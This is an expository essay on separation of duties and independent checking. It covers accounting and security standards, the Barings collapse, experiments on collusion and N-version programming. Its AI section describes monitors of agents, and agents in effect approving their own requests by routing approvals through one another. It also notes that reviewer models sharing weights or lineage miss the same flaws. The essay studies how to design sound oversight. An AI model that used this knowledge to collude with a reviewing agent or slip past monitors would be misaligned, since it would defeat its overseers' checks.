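# Separation of duties and independent checking in AI development and review

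## What separating duties means and what makes a check independent

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no single actor can both complete and approve it. It comes from accounting, where the clerk who deposits the cash does not also reconcile the bank statements, and banks, armies, hospitals and software companies have adopted versions of it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also use it. One engineer writes a code change and another has to approve it, or one team trains a model and another tests it before the company sells it. An AI system can now do the work, the check or both, so it matters whether two formally separate actors would fail in the same cases.

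Banks call the two parties the maker and the checker. The maker enters a transaction, and a second person, the checker, must confirm it before the bank carries it out. More generally, a maker does the work and a checker must examine it before it goes ahead. Either may be a person, a team, a company or a computer program.

Computer security took up the idea in the 1970s. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper, Saltzer and Schroeder included "separation of privilege" among eight design principles. They preferred a lock that needs two keys to a lock that needs one, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the two keys. A single accident or dishonest keyholder is then not enough to open the lock.

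A more recent statement of the rule is control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under AC-5, an organisation must identify and document the duties that need different people, and set access permissions in its computer systems to keep those duties separate. NIST adds that the staff who administer access to a system should not also administer its audit functions, because anyone who held both jobs could give themselves access and then alter the log to hide it. NIST also tells organisations to look at all their systems together, because a person may hold one half of a duty in one system and the other half in another.

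### The main forms

The oldest form of separation gives successive stages of a task to different people. Accountants sort duties into authorisation, custody, record keeping and reconciliation, and ideally nobody performs more than one. In a purchasing department, one employee authorises an order, another takes custody of the goods, a third records the payment, and a fourth compares the records with the stock. An employee who steals from the storeroom then has to hide the loss in records that a colleague keeps. Banking's maker and checker are the smallest version of this arrangement, and the computer scientists David Clark and David Wilson later wrote rules that software could use to enforce it.

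Dual authorisation is different because both people approve the same act. Some bank vaults have two locks, and no employee carries both keys. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. NIST advises organisations that use dual authorisation to consider rotating the approvers to guard against collusion, where a maker and checker, or two approvers, act together to let a known breach through. It also asks them to weigh the risk of waiting for a second approval when public safety or the environment needs an immediate response.

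In independent verification, the second party goes through the work again instead of only approving or rejecting it, for example by recalculating the figures, writing new tests for the program or rerunning the experiment. This takes skill and time, sometimes nearly as much as the original work, so organisations tend to reserve it for cases where mistakes would have very serious consequences.

In an audit by sample, an auditor closely examines a share of the items after they are finished. The work does not have to wait, but the auditor cannot stop a bad item from going out, and the audit depends on records that have not been falsified. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that when a system records a breach instead of preventing it, a clever intruder can undo the record too. NIST insists on keeping access and audit separate, which addresses the same problem.

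### Honest mistakes and concealed misconduct

Checks are meant to catch honest mistakes and to deter or expose hidden misconduct. These purposes call for different designs because the person whose work is being checked behaves differently in each case. Someone who has made an honest mistake wants the checker to find it and will answer questions about it, while someone hiding misconduct studies where the checker looks, chooses what to show and may try to recruit the checker.

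Requiring two signatures on a cheque makes theft by one employee harder, but it does much less to catch a wrong amount on the invoice if both signatories sign whatever the accounts department gives them. The missile crew is a more extreme case. The officers confirm that a launch order is genuine by comparing its code with one in a sealed envelope, but the procedure includes no check on whether the person who gave the order made a mistake.

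It is just as common for a reviewer to be too close to the maker. A reviewer who sees early drafts and knows the system well will find slips quickly and with little effort, but also relies on the maker's explanations and has to keep working with the maker. This closeness mostly helps with catching errors, but it also helps a colleague with something to hide, who learns what the reviewer reads carefully and what the reviewer skims.

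Suppose an auditor examines a random 5% of payments and recognises any problem on sight. The auditor will miss about 95% of isolated errors, but if an employee makes 50 fraudulent payments, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them falls in the sample (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The audit is therefore a poor way to find isolated mistakes but a fairly serious threat to a repeat offender, provided that the offender cannot influence which payments the auditor draws.

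NIST describes AC-5, its separation-of-duties control, as a way to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". Separating duties means that a fraud needs two people instead of one, but it offers little protection once the second person has agreed to take part.

### Four ways a checker can depend on the maker

A check is independent when its result does not depend on the maker's account, authority, incentives or sources of error. Listing different people as maker and checker does not guarantee any of this.

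Authority is the most visible problem. A maker who can overrule the checker, or whose boss can, is not really being checked. Often the maker has indirect power over the result without giving the checker an order, by deciding which parts of the work the checker sees, setting the timetable, or editing the findings before senior managers read them.

A checker can also depend on the maker for information. An auditor who checks a warehouse's stock only by reading the storekeeper's list can confirm that the list adds up, but not that the goods are there. A milder version is the primed check, in which the checker knows the maker's answer or reasoning before starting. Even with full access to the evidence, the checker may then look for reasons to agree.

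Shared incentives can also make a check less independent. Two people with different bosses and different sources may both want the product to ship in March. In a report on the independent verification of software, the National Academies Press noted that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut verification even when the consequences of an undiscovered error justify more of it. Friendship and the hope of another contract create similar pressure, and neither appears on an organisation chart.

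A maker and checker can have a common origin without ever being in contact. They may have learned from the same textbook, use the same faulty tool, or start from the same wrong assumption about what the customer needs. NIST addresses this in its rules for filters, the programs that inspect files as they pass between networks of different security levels. It counts two filters as independent only if they use different code and different supporting libraries, such as two JPEG filters whose libraries come from different vendors. Even if two copies of one filter ran on separate machines under separate administrators, a malicious image that got past one would get past the other.

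A company can stop a checker from depending on the people it checks for authority, information or incentives by changing reporting lines, access to records and pay. None of these changes removes the dependence that comes from a common origin, and a manager who looks only at the organisation chart will not notice it.

### Independence in the IEEE 1012 standard

Software engineers have a formal vocabulary for much of this. Standard 1012 of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) covers verification and validation, which means checking whether software meets its specification and whether it does what its users need. An annex to the 2005 edition defines independence by three parameters (IEEE, 2005). Later editions include one from 2017 (IEEE, 2017).

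Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in developing the software and form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system solves it. They also use their own tools for testing and analysis. Where a separate tool would cost too much they may share one with the developers, but they should first test it for errors that could hide errors in the software. (They may skip that test for off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use.)

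Managerial independence means that an organisation separate from both the developers and the project's managers does the checking. That organisation decides which parts to examine, how and when. It reports to developers and managers at the same time, without clearing its findings with the developers first. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checking budget, so they cannot undermine an inconvenient check by moving its money elsewhere.

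IEEE then grades five common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation, typically another company | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate staff that reports to the main contractor, which also does some or all of the development | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
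| Internal | The developer's own employees, preferably people outside the project | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own employees, who sit in on the project's reviews and mainly check that it follows procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Readers may confuse the last label with "embedded evaluator," a phrase AI companies use for an outside examiner who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. The embedded checkers in IEEE 1012 are employees of the developer.

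Regulations generally require the classical arrangement for software whose failure could cause deaths or the loss of an entire mission. For other software, the weaker arrangements have advantages, which IEEE described in a 2004 standard. Integrated checkers see unfinished work and can return their findings while errors are still easy to correct. Internal checkers already know the system, but according to the standard, they may overlook an error through a common origin with the developers, because they share the assumptions or the development environment that hid it.

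The three parameters match the four dependences only roughly. Managerial independence covers authority. Financial independence covers one large incentive, but checkers with a protected budget may still care about who hires them next. Technical independence has to cover both information and common origin, and it covers common origin less well. A new team with its own tools meets the definition even if all its members learned to program from the people whose code they now check.

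### How much a second check adds

Suppose that each of two checkers misses 20% of the real flaws in a piece of work. This share is the checker's miss rate. It is tempting to multiply, and conclude that both will miss only 20% of 20%, or 4%. The multiplication is correct if the misses of one checker have nothing to do with the misses of the other. In general,

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r √( m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂) )

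where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses. When r is 0 the misses are unrelated. When r is 1 the two checkers miss exactly the same flaws.

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. For each checker, a flaw scores 1 if missed and 0 if caught. The average score is the checker's miss rate m, and the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)). The product of the two checkers' scores is 1 only when both miss the flaw, so its average is the share of flaws that gets past both. That average equals the product of the two miss rates plus r times the product of their standard deviations.

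Correlated errors are mistakes that two actors make on the same items more often than chance would produce. Some correlation is normal even between strangers, because certain flaws are harder for everybody to see. If two checkers each miss 20% of flaws, and r is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss a given flaw is 0.04 + 0.16r. Out of 100 flaws, the first checker alone would miss 20. The second would catch 16 of those if r = 0, 8 if r = 0.5, and none if r = 1, leaving 4, 12 and 20 flaws undetected, respectively.

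The more accurate reviewer is therefore not always the better choice for a second check. Suppose the first reviewer misses 20% of flaws. If the second also misses 20%, and the correlation r between their misses is 0.5, 12 flaws in 100 get past both. If the second instead misses half of all flaws, but independently of the first, only 10 in 100 get past both (0.2 × 0.5).

Correlation between checkers also makes the usual estimate of how many flaws remain too low. Suppose a piece of work has 100 flaws and two checkers find 80 each. If r = 0, they will have 64 findings in common, and the standard estimate of the total is 80 × 80 / 64 = 100, which is right. If r = 0.5, they will have 72 in common, and the estimate falls to about 89. They have found 88 different flaws between them, so only about one seems to be left, when in fact 12 are. The way to detect this error is to plant seeded flaws, faults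 whose number and position somebody already knows, and count how many the checkers miss.

This arithmetic assumes that nobody chooses flaws to get past the checkers. A dishonest maker who knows what both checkers overlook will introduce only flaws of that kind, and the joint miss rate for those is 100% even if r, measured on ordinary mistakes, is zero. Collusion is worse, because the checker sees the flaw and passes it anyway. A low miss rate measured on ordinary mistakes is therefore only weak evidence that the checkers would stop misconduct.

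### Makers and checkers in AI development

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its behaviour comes from its weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. The developer trains the model with software that adjusts the weights in small steps, first until the predictions match a huge collection of text, and then until the model's answers score well on a measure the developer chose.

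An agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. It may read files, run commands and change code. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, explains that people can correct a chatbot's wrong answer before anyone relies on it, but an agent has already acted by the time someone discovers its error. Riskier actions therefore have to be checked before the agent takes them, because a later audit can only establish what happened.

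A model family is the set of models that one developer releases on a common design, usually in several sizes or versions. A model's training lineage consists of its starting weights, its training data, and any teacher models, which are models whose outputs served as its training examples. Models from different families can have overlapping lineages, for example when two companies train on the same web pages or one company uses the other's model as a teacher.

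Building and releasing such a model involves several stages, each of which has work to do and work to check.

| Stage | What the maker does | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collects, filters and labels the training material | Samples it for errors, for planted material and for leaked test questions |
| Training | Chooses the settings and the measure that training will improve, then starts the run | Reviews those choices before the run and examines the logs during it |
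| Evaluation | Tests the model and writes up the results | Repeats the tests, or applies new ones that the maker has not seen |
| Code and safety review | Writes a change to the software, or an argument that the model is safe to use | Looks for faults in the change or the argument before accepting it |
| Release | Proposes to make the model available | Decides whether the evidence is good enough, with the power to refuse |

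Evaluation is a check on training, but it also needs to be checked, because the team that tests a model can report wrong results. Problems in one stage can also affect another. If test questions leak into the training data, the model will score too high, and a second evaluation team that uses the same questions will confirm the false score, even if its management and budget are independent.

Code reviewers usually examine a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code that is checked before anyone merges it. Developers who run agents may add a monitor, an automated system (often a language model) that reads the agents' activity and flags what looks wrong. One agent can write the pull request, a second agent can review it, and a monitor can read the records of both.

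Jing's own design places four roles between an agent and the computer's operating system. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate approves or rejects it, an executor carries out only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. Jing also cites an industry analysis that identifies a weakness particular to agents. A human employee cannot approve their own request, but agents can in effect approve their own by routing approvals through one another.

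The four dependences also apply to a pair of agents, in somewhat different forms. One controlling program may instruct both agents, leaving neither with independent authority. The reviewing agent may read the first agent's summary of a change instead of the change itself. Training takes the place of salaries and careers as a source of shared incentives. If it rewarded both agents for finishing tasks, the reviewer may lean toward approval just as the maker leans toward calling the job done. An engineer can fix much of this by giving the reviewer its own instructions, permissions and access to the evidence, but those changes don't alter the reviewer's weights. If both agents run on the same model, or on models that share much of their lineage, the company has to measure r between them.

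## Barings Bank: a trader who also kept the books

Barings, founded in 1762, was Britain's oldest merchant bank when it collapsed on 26 February 1995. Nick Leeson, an employee in Singapore, had lost £827 million on unauthorised trades. He was able to hide the losses for more than two years because he managed both the trading and the office that recorded it. The main official account is the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, summarised its findings to Parliament (Hansard, 1995).

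### How Leeson hid the losses

A trading firm normally has a front office, which makes the trades, and a back office, which confirms them, records them and settles the payments. The back office also compares the firm's records with the exchange's, so it should notice any trade the firm did not authorise. Leeson ran both offices at Barings Futures Singapore (BFS), a small subsidiary. Clarke dated Leeson's post as general manager to 1992, while Kong, in *Collapse of Barings*, puts the formal appointment in June 1993.

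Leeson was authorised to carry out a form of arbitrage that Barings called "switching". Traders could buy contracts on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares, both in Osaka and on SIMEX, the Singapore exchange. When the two prices drifted apart, Leeson was supposed to buy the cheaper contract, sell the more expensive one and wait for the gap to close. A fall in the index would cost the bank almost nothing, because a gain on one exchange would offset the loss on the other. In early 1995 he was instead buying on both exchanges, which was a bet that the index would rise. He also sold options, which Barings in London had never allowed him to do.

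Leeson put these trades in account 88888, which he had opened in July 1992. It was an error account, where a firm holds trades it cannot immediately match to its records. According to *Not Just One Man*, a chapter on the collapse that quotes the Board's report at length, Leeson had a systems consultant remove the account from the daily reports BFS sent to London.

Leeson shifted losses into error account 88888 with cross trades, in which one member of the exchange is both buyer and seller. On 20 January 1995, for instance, the account bought 6,984 Nikkei contracts from a Barings arbitrage account at 18,950. Leeson then had the settlement staff split the trade in the books into several smaller ones, at altered prices averaging 19,019. Each index point was worth 500 yen per contract, so the alteration moved about 240 million yen of profit into the arbitrage account (6,984 × 69 × 500) and left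 an equal loss in the error account. Five such trades over four days that month added a net 2,245 million yen to the profit Barings thought it was making.

Leeson also had to make the error account look harmless at the end of each month. *How Leeson's deceit went unchecked for months* (Gleeson, 1995), which drew on a confidential report to the bank's administrators, described false entries that shrank the balance to a plausible size. Leeson reversed them a day or more later. Staff had standing instructions to shred the office copy of the account's statements.

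| Period | Profit reported to London | Actual result | Cumulative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | −£21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | −£185 million | £208 million |
| 1995, to the collapse | £18.6 million | −£619 million | £827 million |

Closing Leeson's positions raised the total loss to £927 million, while the group's capital was about £350 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). The bank might have survived if it had found the loss at the end of 1994.

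### The audit and the missing reconciliation

Barings' internal auditors identified the problem in time. They examined BFS in July and August 1994 and described Leeson's double role as "an excessive concentration of powers". The Los Angeles Times (1995) quoted their warning that Leeson, as general manager, could override the controls. They recommended that he give up four duties: supervising the back-office staff, signing cheques, signing off the reconciliation with SIMEX and signing off the bank reconciliations. Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, told them that Leeson would stop immediately. Leeson kept all four duties, and no senior manager in London checked whether he had given them up.

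The same audit gave managers a reason to leave Leeson alone. The Independent reported that the auditors advised Barings to keep him for as long as possible, because the subsidiary's profits would erode if he left for a competitor. They also noted that the back office had no experienced senior staff. Managers replied that Singapore didn't have enough work for a full-time treasury and risk manager, and Barings didn't add one, although the office appeared to earn £28.5 million that year.

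London could also have discovered the losses without removing Leeson from the back office. Futures exchanges demand margin, a cash deposit that a trader must top up as a position loses money. Leeson could leave an account out of a report, but he still had to ask London for the cash. London could have calculated the margin SIMEX required for the positions he reported and compared it with the money he requested, and the difference would have pointed to account 88888.

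Clarke told Parliament that London had sent the money without any independent check on the requests. Many were for round sums, split equally between clients' trades and the bank's own. Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, told the inquiry that this coincidence had made him distrust the figures, but he put it down to poor bookkeeping. Managers apparently believed they were lending clients more than £300 million, although those clients had put up only about £31 million. The sum that London could not reconcile grew from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million on 24 February 1995. Gleeson reported that when Hawes insisted that somebody reconcile the client accounts, Barings gave the job to Jones and Leeson.

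Outside checks also failed. SIMEX wrote to BFS on 11 January 1995 about a margin shortfall of about US$116 million in account 88888, and complained that nobody there could explain it while Leeson was away. Jones let Leeson draft the reply. When Coopers & Lybrand, the external auditors, asked about US$83 million that a New York firm seemed to owe BFS, Leeson produced a forged confirmation.

Barings therefore had plenty of people who could have checked Leeson's work, in the treasury, the credit committee and two sets of auditors. Most of them relied on Leeson for their information, and some had reason to hope that it was true. The draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million after the group had set aside the same amount for bonuses. The deception ended soon after a settlements clerk on secondment from London started asking about the records. On 23 February the clerk found a discrepancy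 and asked Leeson to explain it. He made an excuse, left the office and fled the country that night, and his colleagues found the account the next day.

The Board of Banking Supervision could not determine whether Leeson had acted alone. According to Kong, inspectors appointed by Singapore's finance minister blamed Barings' senior managers for concealing the fraudulent trades. But the government's Commercial Affairs Department, which investigated the alleged fraud, later dropped its investigations of four men, including two of Leeson's supervisors, for lack of grounds. Leeson pleaded guilty to two charges and was sentenced to six and a half years.

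### What the Clark–Wilson model would have required

In 1987, David Clark, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney based a computer security model on the bookkeeping rules that Barings later broke. They argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* that armies mainly need computers to keep secrets, while companies mainly need them to stop people from falsifying records. Computer scientists and auditors met that October to discuss the paper, as recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

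In the Clark–Wilson model, users can change protected records, such as account balances, only by running approved programs called transformation procedures. Each of these must leave valid books valid. Other programs, called integrity verification procedures, test whether the books are valid, for example by comparing the recorded stock with a warehouse count. The computer stores a list of permitted combinations of user, procedure and records, and blocks all others. People must certify that the procedures work and that the list separates duties properly. BFS broke at least five of the model's rules.

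| Clark–Wilson rule | What happened at BFS |
|---|---|
| Only approved procedures may change protected records | Settlement staff altered trade prices on Leeson's instructions |
| The list of who may do what must separate duties | Leeson traded, signed cheques and supervised the people who recorded his trades |
| Every procedure must write to a log that nobody can alter | Staff shredded the office copies of account 88888's statements |
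| Somebody must verify that the records are valid | Leeson signed off the reconciliations with SIMEX and the banks |
| Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it | Leeson had a consultant change the daily reports on his own trading |

Clark and Wilson decided which actions need different people by looking for the points where the books record events in the outside world. If different people make the entries at those points, as in a well-run purchasing department, a false entry by one of them conflicts with an entry by another. For a futures trade, different people would place the order, record it from the exchange's confirmation, release the margin payment and reconcile the totals. Leeson could still have traded aggressively under this arrangement, but the person recording his trades would have taken the price from SIMEX.

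The other rules depend on the rule about certification, because a list of permitted users is useful only if each procedure does what its name suggests. An employee who both approved and used the program for posting trades could approve a version that sends every losing trade to a forgotten account, and then use it. The list of users would still look correct, and the log would show an authorised person running an authorised program. Clark and Wilson therefore barred anyone who can certify a procedure from running it.

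The model would not have been enough by itself. Clerks typed many of the false entries for Leeson, so a list of user names could have shown a trader and a separate settlement team. A computer check would not have revealed that the clerks took orders from the trader. The model requires a human to certify that duties are separate, and that person would have needed to look at who managed whom.

Companies can fix the separation in advance or enforce it one transaction at a time. Under fixed (static) separation, nobody who holds the trader's role can ever hold the settlement role. An auditor can check this by reading the list of roles, but a small office may not have enough people to fill them. Under transaction-by-transaction (dynamic) separation, anybody on a team may enter or approve payments, but the software blocks anyone from doing both for the same payment. This requires a record of who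 performed each earlier step. In 1988 the computer scientist Ravi Sandhu proposed a notation that attaches this record to the payment.

Dynamic separation needs fewer staff but has two weaknesses. A dishonest employee can divide one fraud among several transactions that look unrelated, as Leeson divided his cross trades. Two colleagues can also take turns approving each other's entries, which will pass the computer's check because every payment has two different names on it.

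### Why the second person may go along

Economists have studied how to stop a supervisor from siding with the person they supervise. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) describes an owner who hires an agent to do work and a supervisor to report on the agent. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the agent wants hidden. The supervisor cannot forge evidence but can suppress it, so the agent may offer a bribe for silence.

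Suppose that silence is worth G to the agent, and that only a fraction k of a bribe's value reaches the supervisor, because secret payments are awkward to make. The supervisor can then receive at most kG. If the owner offers a reward R for producing the evidence, the bribe fails whenever

R ≥ kG.

If the agent would gain £100,000 from silence and 40% of any bribe is lost in hiding it, the owner must offer at least £60,000. The owner can reduce that gain, for instance by making the agent's bonus depend less on results, but this gives the agent less reason to work hard. The threat of collusion is therefore expensive even if nobody colludes.

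Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée added a second supervisor in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993). Their internal auditor is cheap but may collude with the manager, while their external auditor costs more but never colludes. The owner does not have to send the external auditor every time. In a simplified version, an internal auditor takes a bribe b and pays a penalty F if the external auditor discovers it, which happens with probability p. Collusion is unprofitable when the expected penalty, pF, is greater than b. With a bribe of £60,000 and a penalty of £300,000, the external auditor has to visit more than one case in five.

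This depends heavily on the external auditor being competent as well as honest, and it also matters who pays the auditor. Coopers & Lybrand's Singapore office judged the controls at BFS satisfactory for 1994. Clarke told Parliament that this was hard to reconcile with the lack of separation there. Barings also shows that supervisors can ignore problems without being bribed. Leeson's superiors proposed a bonus of US$720,000 for him for 1994, and the managers above him would also have benefited if his profits had been real.

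### Experiments on lying and approving together

In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi tested how readily two people lie together. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, a later study based on theirs, describes the design. The two players could not see each other, and each rolled a die in private. Player A reported a number, and player B saw that report before making their own. If the numbers matched, each player stood to earn that many euros, and otherwise they earned nothing. Every pair played 20 rounds, and the computer chose one round at random for payment.

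Honest players would match in about 17% of rounds, but Weisel and Shalvi's pairs reported a match in about 82%. *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty* notes that this was also more than people reported when they rolled and reported alone. Wouda and colleagues later repeated the main version of the experiment and found the same pattern with a smaller effect, which they attributed partly to differences between the participants.

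*Why people engage in corrupt collaboration* offers one explanation from earlier work, which is that people feel torn between being honest and building a relationship of mutual help. When player A reports a six, player B can be honest only by costing a partner money. Player B is not much like a bank's checker, though, because nobody asked player B to verify anything and a lie carried no penalty. The experiment is better evidence about what happens when the second person earns money by agreeing, as managers do when they share a bonus pool with the trader they supervise.

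Other experiments have tested joint approval, which banks and governments often call the four-eyes principle. Schikora (2011) used a standard corruption game, in which one participant can offer a bribe and another, playing an official, can return the favour at other people's expense. The official's decision was made by one person in one version and jointly by two people in the other. The pairs behaved more corruptly than the individuals. Schikora analysed the messages the pairs exchanged and found that talk of their own profit dominated the discussions and displaced concern for others.

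In a student paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, Horten counts two experiments in which the four-eyes principle increased corruption and one in which it reduced it. One of the increases comes from Frank and colleagues (2015). The reduction comes from Anja Bodenschatz and Bernd Irlenbusch (2019), who applied the principle to the briber instead of the official, so that two people had to agree on a bribe. This had no effect when participants played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

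These results count against requiring a second signature from someone who shares the first signatory's bonus and discusses the decision with them beforehand. They don't justify abandoning second signatures, because Schikora's officials decided together and both stood to profit from a bribe. A checker with a separate salary gains nothing from a fraud unless the maker shares the proceeds.

### Rotation, random pairing and rewards

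Organisations rotate staff because people need time to build the trust that collusion requires. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004), Klaus Abbink compared pairs of bribers and officials who stayed together for a whole experiment with pairs that changed every round. Changing the pairs cut the average bribe by almost half. An official who would never meet the same briber again could take the money and do nothing in return, so offering bribes became less worthwhile.

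Rotation can also expose a fraud that one person commits alone, if the fraud needs daily maintenance. Leeson had to reverse false entries, answer the exchange's questions and intercept statements, and a replacement would not have known to do these things. Barings asked an executive, Gerald Ashley, to go to Singapore and supervise the back office, but he declined. The disadvantage of rotation is that newcomers know less. Leeson's superiors in London already understood little about trading on SIMEX, and a new supervisor who learned the business from Leeson would have depended on him for information.

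Random pairing applies the same idea to each transaction. Clark and Wilson recommended choosing at random the people who perform an operation, so that two conspirators would work together only by luck. If a dishonest maker has one accomplice among nine possible checkers and can choose the checker, every fraud gets through. If the computer chooses at random instead, the accomplice has a 1/9 chance of checking any given fraud and a (1/9)⁵ chance, or about 1 in 59,000, of checking five in a row. Abbink's experiment also supports random pairing, because he drew the new pairs at random. The calculation assumes that the other eight checkers are honest and would recognise the fraud. Random pairing gives no protection if all nine would make the same decision, as nine copies of one AI model might.

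Rewards for reporting follow directly from Tirole's inequality. The closest laboratory evidence comes from experiments on price-fixing, where the conspirators are companies. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Maria Bigoni and colleagues let participants form cartels and varied the consequences for members who reported them. Immunity from fines discouraged people from forming cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. When the member who reported also received a reward, participants reported cartels systematically and prices fell.

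The supervisor in Tirole's model cannot forge evidence, but real supervisors sometimes can, and a large reward then gives them a reason to accuse an honest worker or threaten to. Reports also only help if the owner acts on them. Barings' internal auditors described Leeson's conflicting duties in writing about six months before the collapse, and they did so without any special reward.

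## Twenty-seven versions of one program: separate authors, shared mistakes

N-version programming is a way of making software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. All N versions run on the same input, and another program, the voter, compares their outputs and outputs the majority answer. If one of three versions contains a mistake, the other two can outvote it. Chen and Avizienis, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed the method in the 1970s.

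Rotation and random pairing separate people who might conspire. In N-version programming, the programmers already work separately and have no reason to deceive the voter. But they studied similar courses and work from the same specification, the document that describes what the program must do. Experiments in the 1980s measured how much these similarities matter.

### What the method assumes

Engineers had long protected hardware by installing spare copies of a part, which tend to wear out at different times. Copies of a program all contain the same mistakes, so somebody has to write each version separately. Engineers hoped that separate authors would make unrelated mistakes. If each version fails on a share p of inputs, independently of the others, at least two of three versions fail on a share 3p² − 2p³. If each version failed once in a thousand inputs, a majority vote of the three would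 then be wrong only about three times in a million.

Advocates expected this to save money as well. Avizienis suggested that the versions could be tested less than usual and still make a reliable system together. Others proposed testing cheaply by running two versions on a huge number of cases and assuming that the output was right whenever they agreed.

Some engineers already relied on paired programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish State Railways used two programs for signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when their outputs differed. Neither arrangement would have detected a mistake that both programs made.

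### The experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported the first rigorous test of the assumption. Students wrote the "launch interceptor" program, a simplified piece of an anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 points from a radar, tests them against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 true-or-false results, the last of which is the launch decision.

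Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal. They could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with one another. Each student received 15 worked examples for debugging. The finished program then had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Each program got a different set so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from every program. The researchers also gave everyone the same function for comparing decimal numbers, because rounding differences had looked like failures in an earlier experiment.

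Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program, which had already gone through several million tests. They counted a version as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the gold program's. The versions were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more versions failed on the same input.

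| Versions failing on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Some joint failures would happen by chance. If version i fails on a share pᵢ of inputs and the failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum of 27 terms, one for each version failing while the other 26 succeed. Two or more therefore fail with probability P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured failure rates, this predicts about 127 joint failures in a million inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworked the data. The test statistic compares the observed number K with the prediction for n inputs:

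z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)).

If failures were independent, z would exceed 2.33 only 1% of the time. Knight and Leveson obtained 100.51 and rejected independence.

Versions from different universities failed on the same inputs, so the students' universities do not explain the overlap. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them and on 936 in total. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been about 0.3 (323 × 936 / 1,000,000). Version 7, also from Virginia, failed 71 times, and versions 12 and 14, both from Irvine, failed with it each time. A majority vote among 7, 12 and 14 would have been no more reliable than version 7 alone.

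### What the authors got wrong

The researchers found 45 faults in the programs, and about half appeared in two or more versions. Mistakes found in only one version were often slips, such as typing the wrong array index. The shared mistakes were more obscure. For example, four authors compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but the computer's limited precision made them give different answers in borderline cases.

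Another shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one author forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake caused 231 failures in one version and only 37 in another because the surrounding code was different, but the first version failed whenever the second did.

Knight and Leveson thought the programs shared mistakes because some parts of the problem were harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had given them trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. They also suggested that compilers and tests remove many individual slips but leave common misconceptions in place. If so, the errors that remain in well-tested work are more correlated than those in a first draft.

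### Why separate authors fail together

Eckhardt and Lee, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), had already explained how programmers can make the same mistakes without any contact with each other. They imagined a large population of programmers who might be asked to write the program. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of these programmers whose program would fail on it.

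Pick one programmer at random, and the resulting program fails on x with probability θ(x). Pick another separately, and the probability is again θ(x), whatever the first one did. Both programs therefore fail on x with probability θ(x)². Nobody knows in advance which input will arrive, so the overall probability is the average of θ² across inputs, written E[θ²]. The variance of θ is defined as Var(θ) = E[θ²] − E[θ]², which gives

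P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

Multiplying the two programs' overall failure probabilities gives E[θ]². Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult. The two programs fail independently on any particular input, but a failure by the first is evidence that the input was hard, which makes a failure by the second more likely.

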